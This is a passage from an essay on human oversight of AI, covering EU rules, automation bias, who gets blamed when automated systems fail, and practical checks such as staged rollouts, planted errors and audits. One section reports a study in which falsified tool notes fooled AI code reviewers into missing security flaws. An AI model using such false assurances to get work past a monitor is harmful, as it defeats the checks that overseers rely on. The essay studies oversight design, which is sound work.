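These requirements are sensible, but an overseer could meet all of them and still miss most errors, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure what share of errors overseers catch. A stop button is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. The doctors who classified heart sounds were free to reject the AI's advice, but few of them realized that the AI had broken down. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to resist it either, since flawed advice seemed to mislead even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained to evaluate AI output critically.

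The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone may act on it. If each of them would accept 30% of false matches and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 15%, so the second person halves the number that get through. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

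Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened organizations' general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, so they now only have to take measures to support this. A separate article still requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

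Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

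Because the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organization can avoid it by adding a reviewer. Regulators anticipated this, and their guidance says the reviewer's involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a review is a token one, because if clerks change only one draft in a hundred, they could be careless or the assistant could be very good.

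### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that an official keep discretion over the result, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that all three kinds of policy assign people oversight they are unable to do, and make faulty systems look acceptable by promising that somebody will catch the mistakes.

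The first claim is a little too strong. Reviewers catch some errors, and they do much better when they know more than the AI or can quickly check its findings. But Green is right that a policy cannot simply rely on reviewers to catch errors, because the share they catch varies so much between tasks.

One of Green's examples of the second flaw is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis could not challenge how the program had calculated his score. The court let judges keep using such scores, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence and came with a written warning about the program's limits. The court thus treated the judge's discretion as a reason to accept a program that the defendant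 could not examine.

Such a policy can increase errors even when the reviewer catches some of them. Suppose a manager can choose between an assistant that gets 1% of letters wrong and a cheaper one that gets 2% wrong. The manager would buy the better one if nobody reviewed the letters, but feels safe buying the cheaper one because a clerk will check every letter. If the clerk catches 30% of its errors, 1.4% of letters go out wrong, compared with 1% from the better assistant without review. Green's examples show officials using human oversight to defend doubtful systems, but they do not show how often those officials would otherwise have chosen better ones.

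Green's alternative would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A small, inexpensive test can provide the evidence. If clerks caught 60 of 100 wrong drafts in a realistic test, a pension agency could be fairly confident that they catch at least half. Finding 100 naturally occurring errors would take longer, since someone would have to recheck about 5,000 drafts if 2% were wrong. The agency would have to repeat the test from time to time, because updates to the assistant and turnover among the clerks can change the result.

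Demanding proof only from the new system is risky. Few agencies know how many errors their staff make by hand, and an agency that cannot prove its reviewers are effective might keep a manual process that is worse. A fair version of Green's test would compare the reviewed system with the way the agency works now. Public approval can settle whether people want an algorithm to influence prison sentences, but not whether reviewers catch its errors.

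### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argued that people who work with automated systems can end up in a similar role, protecting the system instead. When it fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, though they may have had little control over what it did.

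One of her cases is the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

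Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. The car was a modified Volvo that came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off without fully replacing them, and the NTSB told the US Senate that this had removed a layer of protection. Elish notes that the Volvo's own brakes would probably have stopped the car in time. The Daily Herald reported that Uber's own system could not brake automatically in an emergency and relied on the operator. Its software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

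Within days, television channels were replaying a video of the operator looking down just before the crash. Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. A year later, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, 2019). In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

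The NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and Uber's tests relied on one person doing exactly that. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. The criminal case, however, held only the operator responsible.

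Elish also argues that official rules can determine in advance who will be blamed. On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, after which the crew fatally stalled the plane. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that definition the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so only the crew could have failed. An AI supplier could likewise list the assistant's known weaknesses in the manual, tell the customer to review every output, and treat any error the customer misses as the customer's fault. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article for privacy professionals, predicts that how closely an overseer followed the instructions will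 matter when an AI system causes harm.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) observe in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people often blame the software when automated cars crash, even if the driver was misusing it. Whether an operator becomes a moral crumple zone therefore depends on who looks guilty in the first few days after a failure.

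### What "reviewer error" leaves out

When an inquiry stops at "reviewer error," it has usually found a real mistake, but the organization does not learn how the wrong output reached the reviewer.

Suppose 100 wrong letters leave the pension office in a month. An out-of-date rate table caused 60 of them, and the other 40 were ordinary bad drafts. Clerks approved all 100, so if the incident form records only who approved each letter, the office will attribute every error to clerks. The manager sends the clerks on a course, which raises the share of wrong letters they catch from 30% to 40%. About 86 wrong letters then go out each month. Replacing the rate table instead would have reduced the number to 40.

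Most of the wrong letters began with someone failing to update the table, but the form also makes it look as though the assistant has moved error from calculation to review.

Road safety has a well-known example of this problem. Kahn and colleagues quote the transport writer David Zipper, who objects to the common claim that 94% of crashes are solely due to human error. The number comes from a US government survey that gave each crash a single "critical reason", often the last failure before the crash. The government warned in its own summary against treating that reason as the cause. A survey designed this way will mostly assign the critical reason to drivers, since they are usually the last people who could have prevented the crash.

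At worst, an organization may record human wrongdoing that never happened. The UK Post Office's accounting system showed money missing from local branches when it was not, and 736 of the people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted as a result. Kahn and colleagues regard this as automation bias, because those who trusted the system believed that hundreds of branch managers were thieves rather than that the software was wrong. The software did not involve AI, but anyone who counted those convictions as human failings would have miscounted the failings and blamed the wrong people.

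An organization can avoid the simplest version of this mistake by recording, at least, where each undetected error entered and which checks it passed. Tracing blame further back is not always fairer, because nearly every error has some earlier decision behind it, and a reviewer who approves letters without opening them has done something wrong however bad the rate table was.

### What is a signature for?

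One reason to require a reviewer's signature is to catch errors. The signature also identifies who is responsible and gives people affected by the decision somebody to appeal to. These purposes depend to different degrees on the share of errors the reviewer catches.

The number of errors a review prevents depends directly on the reviewers' catch rate. If an office sends 10,000 letters a month, 200 of them are wrong and clerks catch 10% of those, the review saves 20 members from a wrong figure. At five minutes a letter, it takes 833 hours, or about 42 hours for each error caught. That might be worthwhile if a wrong letter could make someone lose their house. But the clerks would cancel the benefit if they introduced a mistake into one in every 490 correct letters. With a catch rate this low, the office could probably prevent more errors by using those hours for something else.

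A reviewer who signs a letter keeps only some of the responsibility for it. The signature can still establish who must answer questions and correct the letter, and it gives the signer a reason to be careful. Holding the signer responsible works well for lawyers citing cases, because they can easily check that each case exists. It is much less fair to punish a clerk for missing an error that nine out of ten clerks would have missed. Blaming the clerk also gives managers less reason to fix the rate table or reduce the caseload, which the clerk can't do. When reviewers catch few of the errors, the organization should answer for the ones they miss, even if a clerk's name is on the letter.

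The chance to appeal is the safeguard most likely to work, because a person who handles a complaint is better placed to catch an error than one who reads every draft. Suppose 140 wrong letters go out and a fifth of the recipients complain, along with 50 members whose letters were correct. More than a third of the complaints are then justified, compared with 2% of the drafts, so the clerk has good reason to check carefully. The member may also say what is wrong, such as five missing years of service. A clerk who misses nine out of ten errors in routine review might well find most of the errors that members complain about.

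Members can still appeal a letter that no one signed beforehand, though. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention after some fully automated decisions. If an office adds a clerk to every decision, Article 22 may no longer apply, and members would then lose that right in exchange for a review that seldom changes anything. Whoever hears an appeal also needs the authority to change the result, and preferably isn't the clerk who approved it. Appeals help only people who suspect a mistake. In this example, 112 members with wrong letters never complain, and those whose pensions are too high have little reason to.

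## What works better than one reviewer at the end?

A clerk who reads every draft can catch errors only just before a letter goes out, and members can appeal a wrong letter only afterward. An office can also check for errors where they begin, for example when a technician loads a new rate table. Software companies have the most experience with checking setup, and most experiments on review come from medicine. The evidence for many of these checks is thin, but some are easy enough to be worth trying anyway.

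### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged rollout, an organization applies a change to a small part of its work, compares the results with the rest, and goes further only if nothing looks wrong. Software engineers call the first stage a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version of a web service that fails on 20% of requests. If engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%, and they can withdraw it before it does more damage. In Google's experience, new code and new settings trigger most incidents. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's automated system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

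Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used to release new software in stages but not new settings. On 18 November 2025, faulty settings spread across its network almost instantly and disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, InfoQ (2026) reported. On 5 December, another change that took effect instantly affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Cloudflare had not finished the fix it planned after the November outage, and a kill switch set off the December fault.

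Cloudflare now releases most settings in stages, and software reverses a change if the network starts to fail. The company says this would have prevented both outages. That is plausible because the faults produced error messages that software can count.

A wrong pension letter produces no error message, so somebody has to recalculate some of the letters from the first stage. If the wrong rate table has spoiled every letter, the first recalculation will reveal it. But if a new version of the assistant mishandles one letter in 100, a sample of 20 letters has only an 18% chance of including a bad one.

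Even an imperfect first stage can help a lot. In the invented office that produces 10,000 documents a month, setup errors spoiled an average of 20 documents a month. If the office first tries each change on 5% of the affected documents and notices half of the faults at that stage, the average falls to about 10.5.

An organization can also permanently limit how far a fault spreads. Cloudflare runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and sends changes to customers on its free plan first. This protects paying customers at the expense of those on the free plan. A pension office could start with estimates, which it can correct before anyone retires, and leave final awards until later. It could also keep a separate rate table for each pension scheme, so that a mistake in one would affect only that scheme's members.

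Some software safeguards would not suit an office. Cloudflare's system keeps using its old settings when it cannot read new ones, but in a pension office, using the old rate table may itself be the error.

### Should a second person approve changes?

The SEC thought that a second person could have prevented Knight's disaster by checking the installation. Hospitals have more experience with such checks, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The second nurse prevented about one error in every 1,160 medicines. If each check took two minutes, that nurse would work for about 39 hours to prevent one error. A later systematic review found too little evidence to say whether double-checking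 works.

Part of the problem is that hospitals use the same name for different procedures. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, some nurses verify the details independently, while others confirm what a colleague has just told them, and both leave the same record. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse also lead people to skip the check.

A second person's time is much better used on a rate table. Two people could each enter the new rates from the official source, and software could compare the two versions. This might take an extra hour a year, and it would protect every letter that uses a rate. It would not help if both people used the same outdated document.

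DORA's survey research found no evidence that formal approval by people outside a team reduced the share of software changes that failed. Such approval also slowed teams down, so they released larger batches less often, which made failures more likely. DORA recommended review by colleagues instead, combined with automated tests.

The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examined how British financial firms manage technology changes. Changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers in 2019 but 24% of the severe ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The firms' approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. The FCA suggested that the boards might be coordinating changes rather than checking them, though staff may also have prepared their proposals well because they expected scrutiny.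 Regulation Tomorrow adds that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. Neither the FCA nor DORA randomly assigned firms to different methods, so better-run firms may simply prefer small changes.

A senior engineer who must approve every change becomes another reviewer at the end, with less time for each change. Managers are often tempted to add this kind of approval after an accident. Amazon reportedly planned, after several outages, to require it for AI-assisted changes by less experienced engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon denied that it required such approval and said that only one of the incidents involved AI.

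### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is the obvious remedy for reviewers who follow an AI too readily. The best-known positive result comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021). It asked 199 people recruited online to choose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace in photographed meals. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

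| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse with cognitive forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, cognitive forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and few offices would keep an assistant that made so many errors.

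Later results have been less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea, and the trial could not show much about whether answering first protects doctors from its mistakes.

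Judging first also did not help the people who classified heart sounds with a deteriorating AI. Amoei and colleagues mention a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found it could worsen automation bias.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the versions of this method that reduced reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A frustrated clerk may type any figure just to reveal the assistant's answer.

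In Everett's trial, an AI that went second received the doctor's answers and often repeated them. An office can easily avoid this by keeping the clerk's answer from the AI until both have finished. People who judge first can still learn from the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed cases on their own, then corrected between 35% and 47% of their mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestions, though they also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis.

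### A traffic light for doctors

An organization can show people which answers need more thought instead of making them think first. The group in Pakistan that had shown that flawed AI advice could mislead trained doctors tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In it, 72 physicians who had completed training in using AI assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

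Half of the physicians in the trial formed a control group and saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. Three AI models from different families had rated each recommendation, and the light reflected their average rating. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

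This is one of the better results from changing how people review AI. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. Getting the ratings also adds little time, since three models can rate a recommendation in seconds.

The trial does not show which part of the nudge worked. The warning about general accuracy may have done little, while the light may have worked because three more AI models had checked the answer. Those models may also find planted errors more easily than natural ones, because different models often make the same mistakes. The benefit could therefore be smaller in the workplace.

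Errors were also far more common than they would be in most offices. Suppose 2% of 10,000 drafts are wrong, and the light turns red for 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones. Clerks would see 1,140 red lights, and only 160 (14%) would mark real errors. They might start ignoring red lights, as doctors ignored drug warnings. An office would need to set the threshold using its own work and keep measuring how often clerks act on the light.

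### Giving people fewer cases

With selective referral, an AI handles the cases it is confident about and people take the others. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes such a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. In his group's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve their reading of chest X-rays on average, mainly because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar suggested that clinicians should see the AI's advice on their share of the cases only when they were unsure.

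The Swedish breast-screening trial used a milder version, in which a person still read every image but only the riskiest ones got a second reader. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay that makes a stronger case for leaving people out, arguing that people who correct a consistently better AI are likely to make its results worse. That fits the earlier experiments but applies less well to a clerk who knows something that is not in the file.

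In the invented office, reviewers read all 10,000 drafts and catch 30% of the 200 wrong ones, so 140 get through. Suppose the office instead sends reviewers only 2,000 drafts and gives them five times as long for each, and they catch 60% of the wrong drafts in that group.

| Share of wrong drafts among those referred | Wrong drafts reviewers see | Errors they catch | Errors that escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
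| 70% | 140 | 84 | 116 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| 40% | 80 | 48 | 152 |

Selective referral improves on full review here only if the 2,000 referred drafts include more than half of the wrong ones. If the assistant is often confident and wrong, the office would do better to choose drafts by type, such as divorces and interrupted service. Amoei and colleagues similarly recommend that medical reviewers see rare, unusual or urgent cases, along with answers that change when someone runs the model again. They would also ask a second doctor who has seen neither answer when the first doctor and the AI disagree.

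A cap on each reviewer's workload is simpler. If two clerks have 140 hours each to review 10,000 letters, they can spend about 1.7 minutes on each letter. If recalculating a pension takes five minutes, they can properly review only about a third of the letters. A cap would make the manager hire more people, refer fewer letters, or admit that most will go out unchecked. There is little good evidence on where to set a cap for reviewing AI output. An office could find out by giving clerks different numbers of letters and comparing how many planted errors they catch.

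### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports test baggage screeners with software that occasionally inserts a gun or bomb into a bag's X-ray image and records whether the screener spots it. An office could test its reviewers the same way with deliberately wrong pension letters, as long as the software stops those letters from reaching members.

A catch rate of 60%, measured with 100 planted errors, is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The margin shrinks to about 5 points with 400 planted errors and grows to about 21 points for one clerk who sees 20. An office can therefore use these tests to check whether its review works, but not to rank its clerks fairly. It should also record how many correct letters reviewers change, because someone who rejects every draft would catch every planted error.

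The result depends on which errors the office plants. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers examined a sample of errors that researchers had inserted into medical answers and judged that about 80% could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They agreed about most dose errors, but less about errors such as exaggerated confidence. An office could plant copies of its assistant's real mistakes, since an invented typing error may be much easier to catch.

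People also look harder when they know they are being tested. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing checks of scientific work. The protocol starts with an independently established answer, inserts one known error, and compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit the document. If clerks catch 80% of planted errors during an announced test and 40% on an ordinary day, the office should rely on the 40% figure.

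### Auditing what went out

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but to learn how many errors reach members, the office has to recheck a random sample of the letters it has sent. If a share p of letters is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong letter in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of letters that are wrong | Letters to audit for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
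| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 20 minutes a letter, auditing 299 letters takes about 100 hours. If the auditor finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If the auditor finds one, the rate could be nearly 2%. These figures assume that the auditor never misses an error. An auditor who catches 80% of errors would have to check 373 letters and find none to support the same 1% limit. If only 2% of letters involve a divorce, a random sample of 299 would contain about six of them, so the office should sample awkward cases separately.

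AI can do much of the searching for errors, but people need to check what it rejects as well as what it reports. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes, a physician reviewed 21 errors that the AI auditing system had confirmed and nine possible errors that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 and judged all nine rejected items to be real failures. The system had strict rules about which failures were important enough to count, so its total left some out.

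When an assistant takes several steps, auditing only the final answer can miss unsafe decisions made along the way. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) used AI models to judge each decision a clinical AI made before reaching a diagnosis. Every model flagged a potentially unsafe decision in most of the cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, though the models' ratings of how severe the harm could be differed. A pension assistant could likewise state the right amount but open another member's file in the process.

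### Watching the whole operation

Some errors are easier to see across thousands of cases than in one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which people look for changes in the AI's behaviour over many cases and redesign or retrain it.

If an old rate table makes every pension 3% too low, each letter still looks reasonable. But if the standard deviation of pensions is half their average, chance would usually move the average pension across 2,000 letters by only about 1.1%, so a 3% drop should stand out. Monitoring the average takes almost no work, but it would miss a fault that made some pensions too high and others too low, and it could raise a false alarm if many part-time workers retired at once.

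Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer could be more useful for detecting a malfunctioning AI than for helping the individual reviewer. Suppose doctors classify 75% of heart sounds correctly on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with the AI on about 30% of recordings if it were right 90% of the time, and on 75% if it were always wrong. A computer that counted disagreements could detect the malfunction within a few dozen recordings, even if none of the doctors suspected it.

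Clerks can also help find the cause of the errors they catch. Five clerks might each correct a wrong rate in one letter and move on, as nurses in the Korean intensive-care units fixed faulty prescriptions without recording it. If all five file a near-miss report, a technician can find the table with the wrong rate that day. People are more likely to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment, and less likely if their manager rewards teams for having few reports. Anonymity may be one reason reports rose so much at the hospital that moved them online.

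Somebody must also be able to act on a warning. Amoei and colleagues recommend naming people who can pause an AI tool, and requiring them to order a new audit after any major update. Pausing it is safer if staff can work without it. Cloudflare used its own products to control access to its systems, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it. It created backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. A pension office could work without its assistant for a day each quarter. It would lose that day's savings, but staff might discover that nobody has an up-to-date copy of the rates.

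High-reliability researchers recommend double-checking, near-miss reporting, authority to stop work, deference to expertise and emergency drills. Comparative studies in hospitals have tested double-checking, with uncertain results. The evidence for the other practices comes mainly from case studies and organizations' own accounts. Kahn and colleagues recommend high-reliability principles for managing AI but did not test them.

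Their own comparison of two missile-defence systems is hard to interpret. The US Army ran its Patriot batteries in automatic mode by default and trained crews with rote drills. In 2003, Patriots were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. Two of them killed a total of three people. In some of the incidents, a person had approved the attack. The Navy taught crews of a similar system to rely more on their own judgement, but the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their system had correctly identified as civilian. There were too few accidents to show which approach is safer.

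### Can another AI do the checking?

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read every draft at little cost. Cloudflare uses one to check all new code against its engineering rules and request extra human review when the code doesn't follow them. This works well for rules that are already written down, such as a ban on a command that contributed to an outage. It is less useful for problems nobody has thought of, and a second model may miss the same things as the first.

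False evidence can also mislead an AI reviewer. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested 11 model configurations on pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes from a program-analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that a missing safeguard was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. After an alarm, the models looked for the safeguard and often found it, but an assurance gave them no reason to look.

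Telling the reviewing model to be more sceptical of the notes did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when a model checked each note against the code in a separate step and the reviewing model then saw which notes had failed. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. The study covered only code, but it suggests that an AI checking a pension letter should get the member's file and the official rates, without the assistant's claim to have "verified" the amount.

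Amoei and colleagues propose testing whether an AI reviewer adds anything by having clinicians and the AI assess the same cases separately. In their invented example, clinicians get 9.5% of cases wrong, the AI gets 7.5% wrong, and both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many as expected if their errors were independent. They would reject a pair with this much overlap. That seems too strict, because the AI is right in 84% of the cases that the clinicians get wrong, compared with 92.5% if the errors were independent. A better test would be whether clinicians who see the AI's answer make fewer errors in total, including any they make by following its bad advice.

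### Where to put each check

An office with limited time should start with checks for errors that can spoil many letters at once. The table below gives the nearest practical check for each kind of error in the pension office.

| Error | Check closest to it | How the check can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying an unsuitable assistant | Test it on the office's own awkward files before buying | The test leaves out a rare kind of case |
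| Loading the wrong rate table | Two people enter the rates separately, then the office recalculates a few letters from a small first batch | Both people use the same outdated source |
| Attaching the wrong member's file | Software compares the file with the member's request | The request contains the wrong membership number |
| Sending a wrong draft | A clerk recalculates the amount in doubtful or high-stakes cases | The assistant is wrong in a case that nobody thought doubtful |
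| Reviewing carelessly | Planted errors and random audits | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Handling an outage badly | Regular practice without the assistant | Staff practise only on simple letters |
| Missing a change in the law | A named person updates the rates, and software monitors average pensions | The change affects too few members to move the average |
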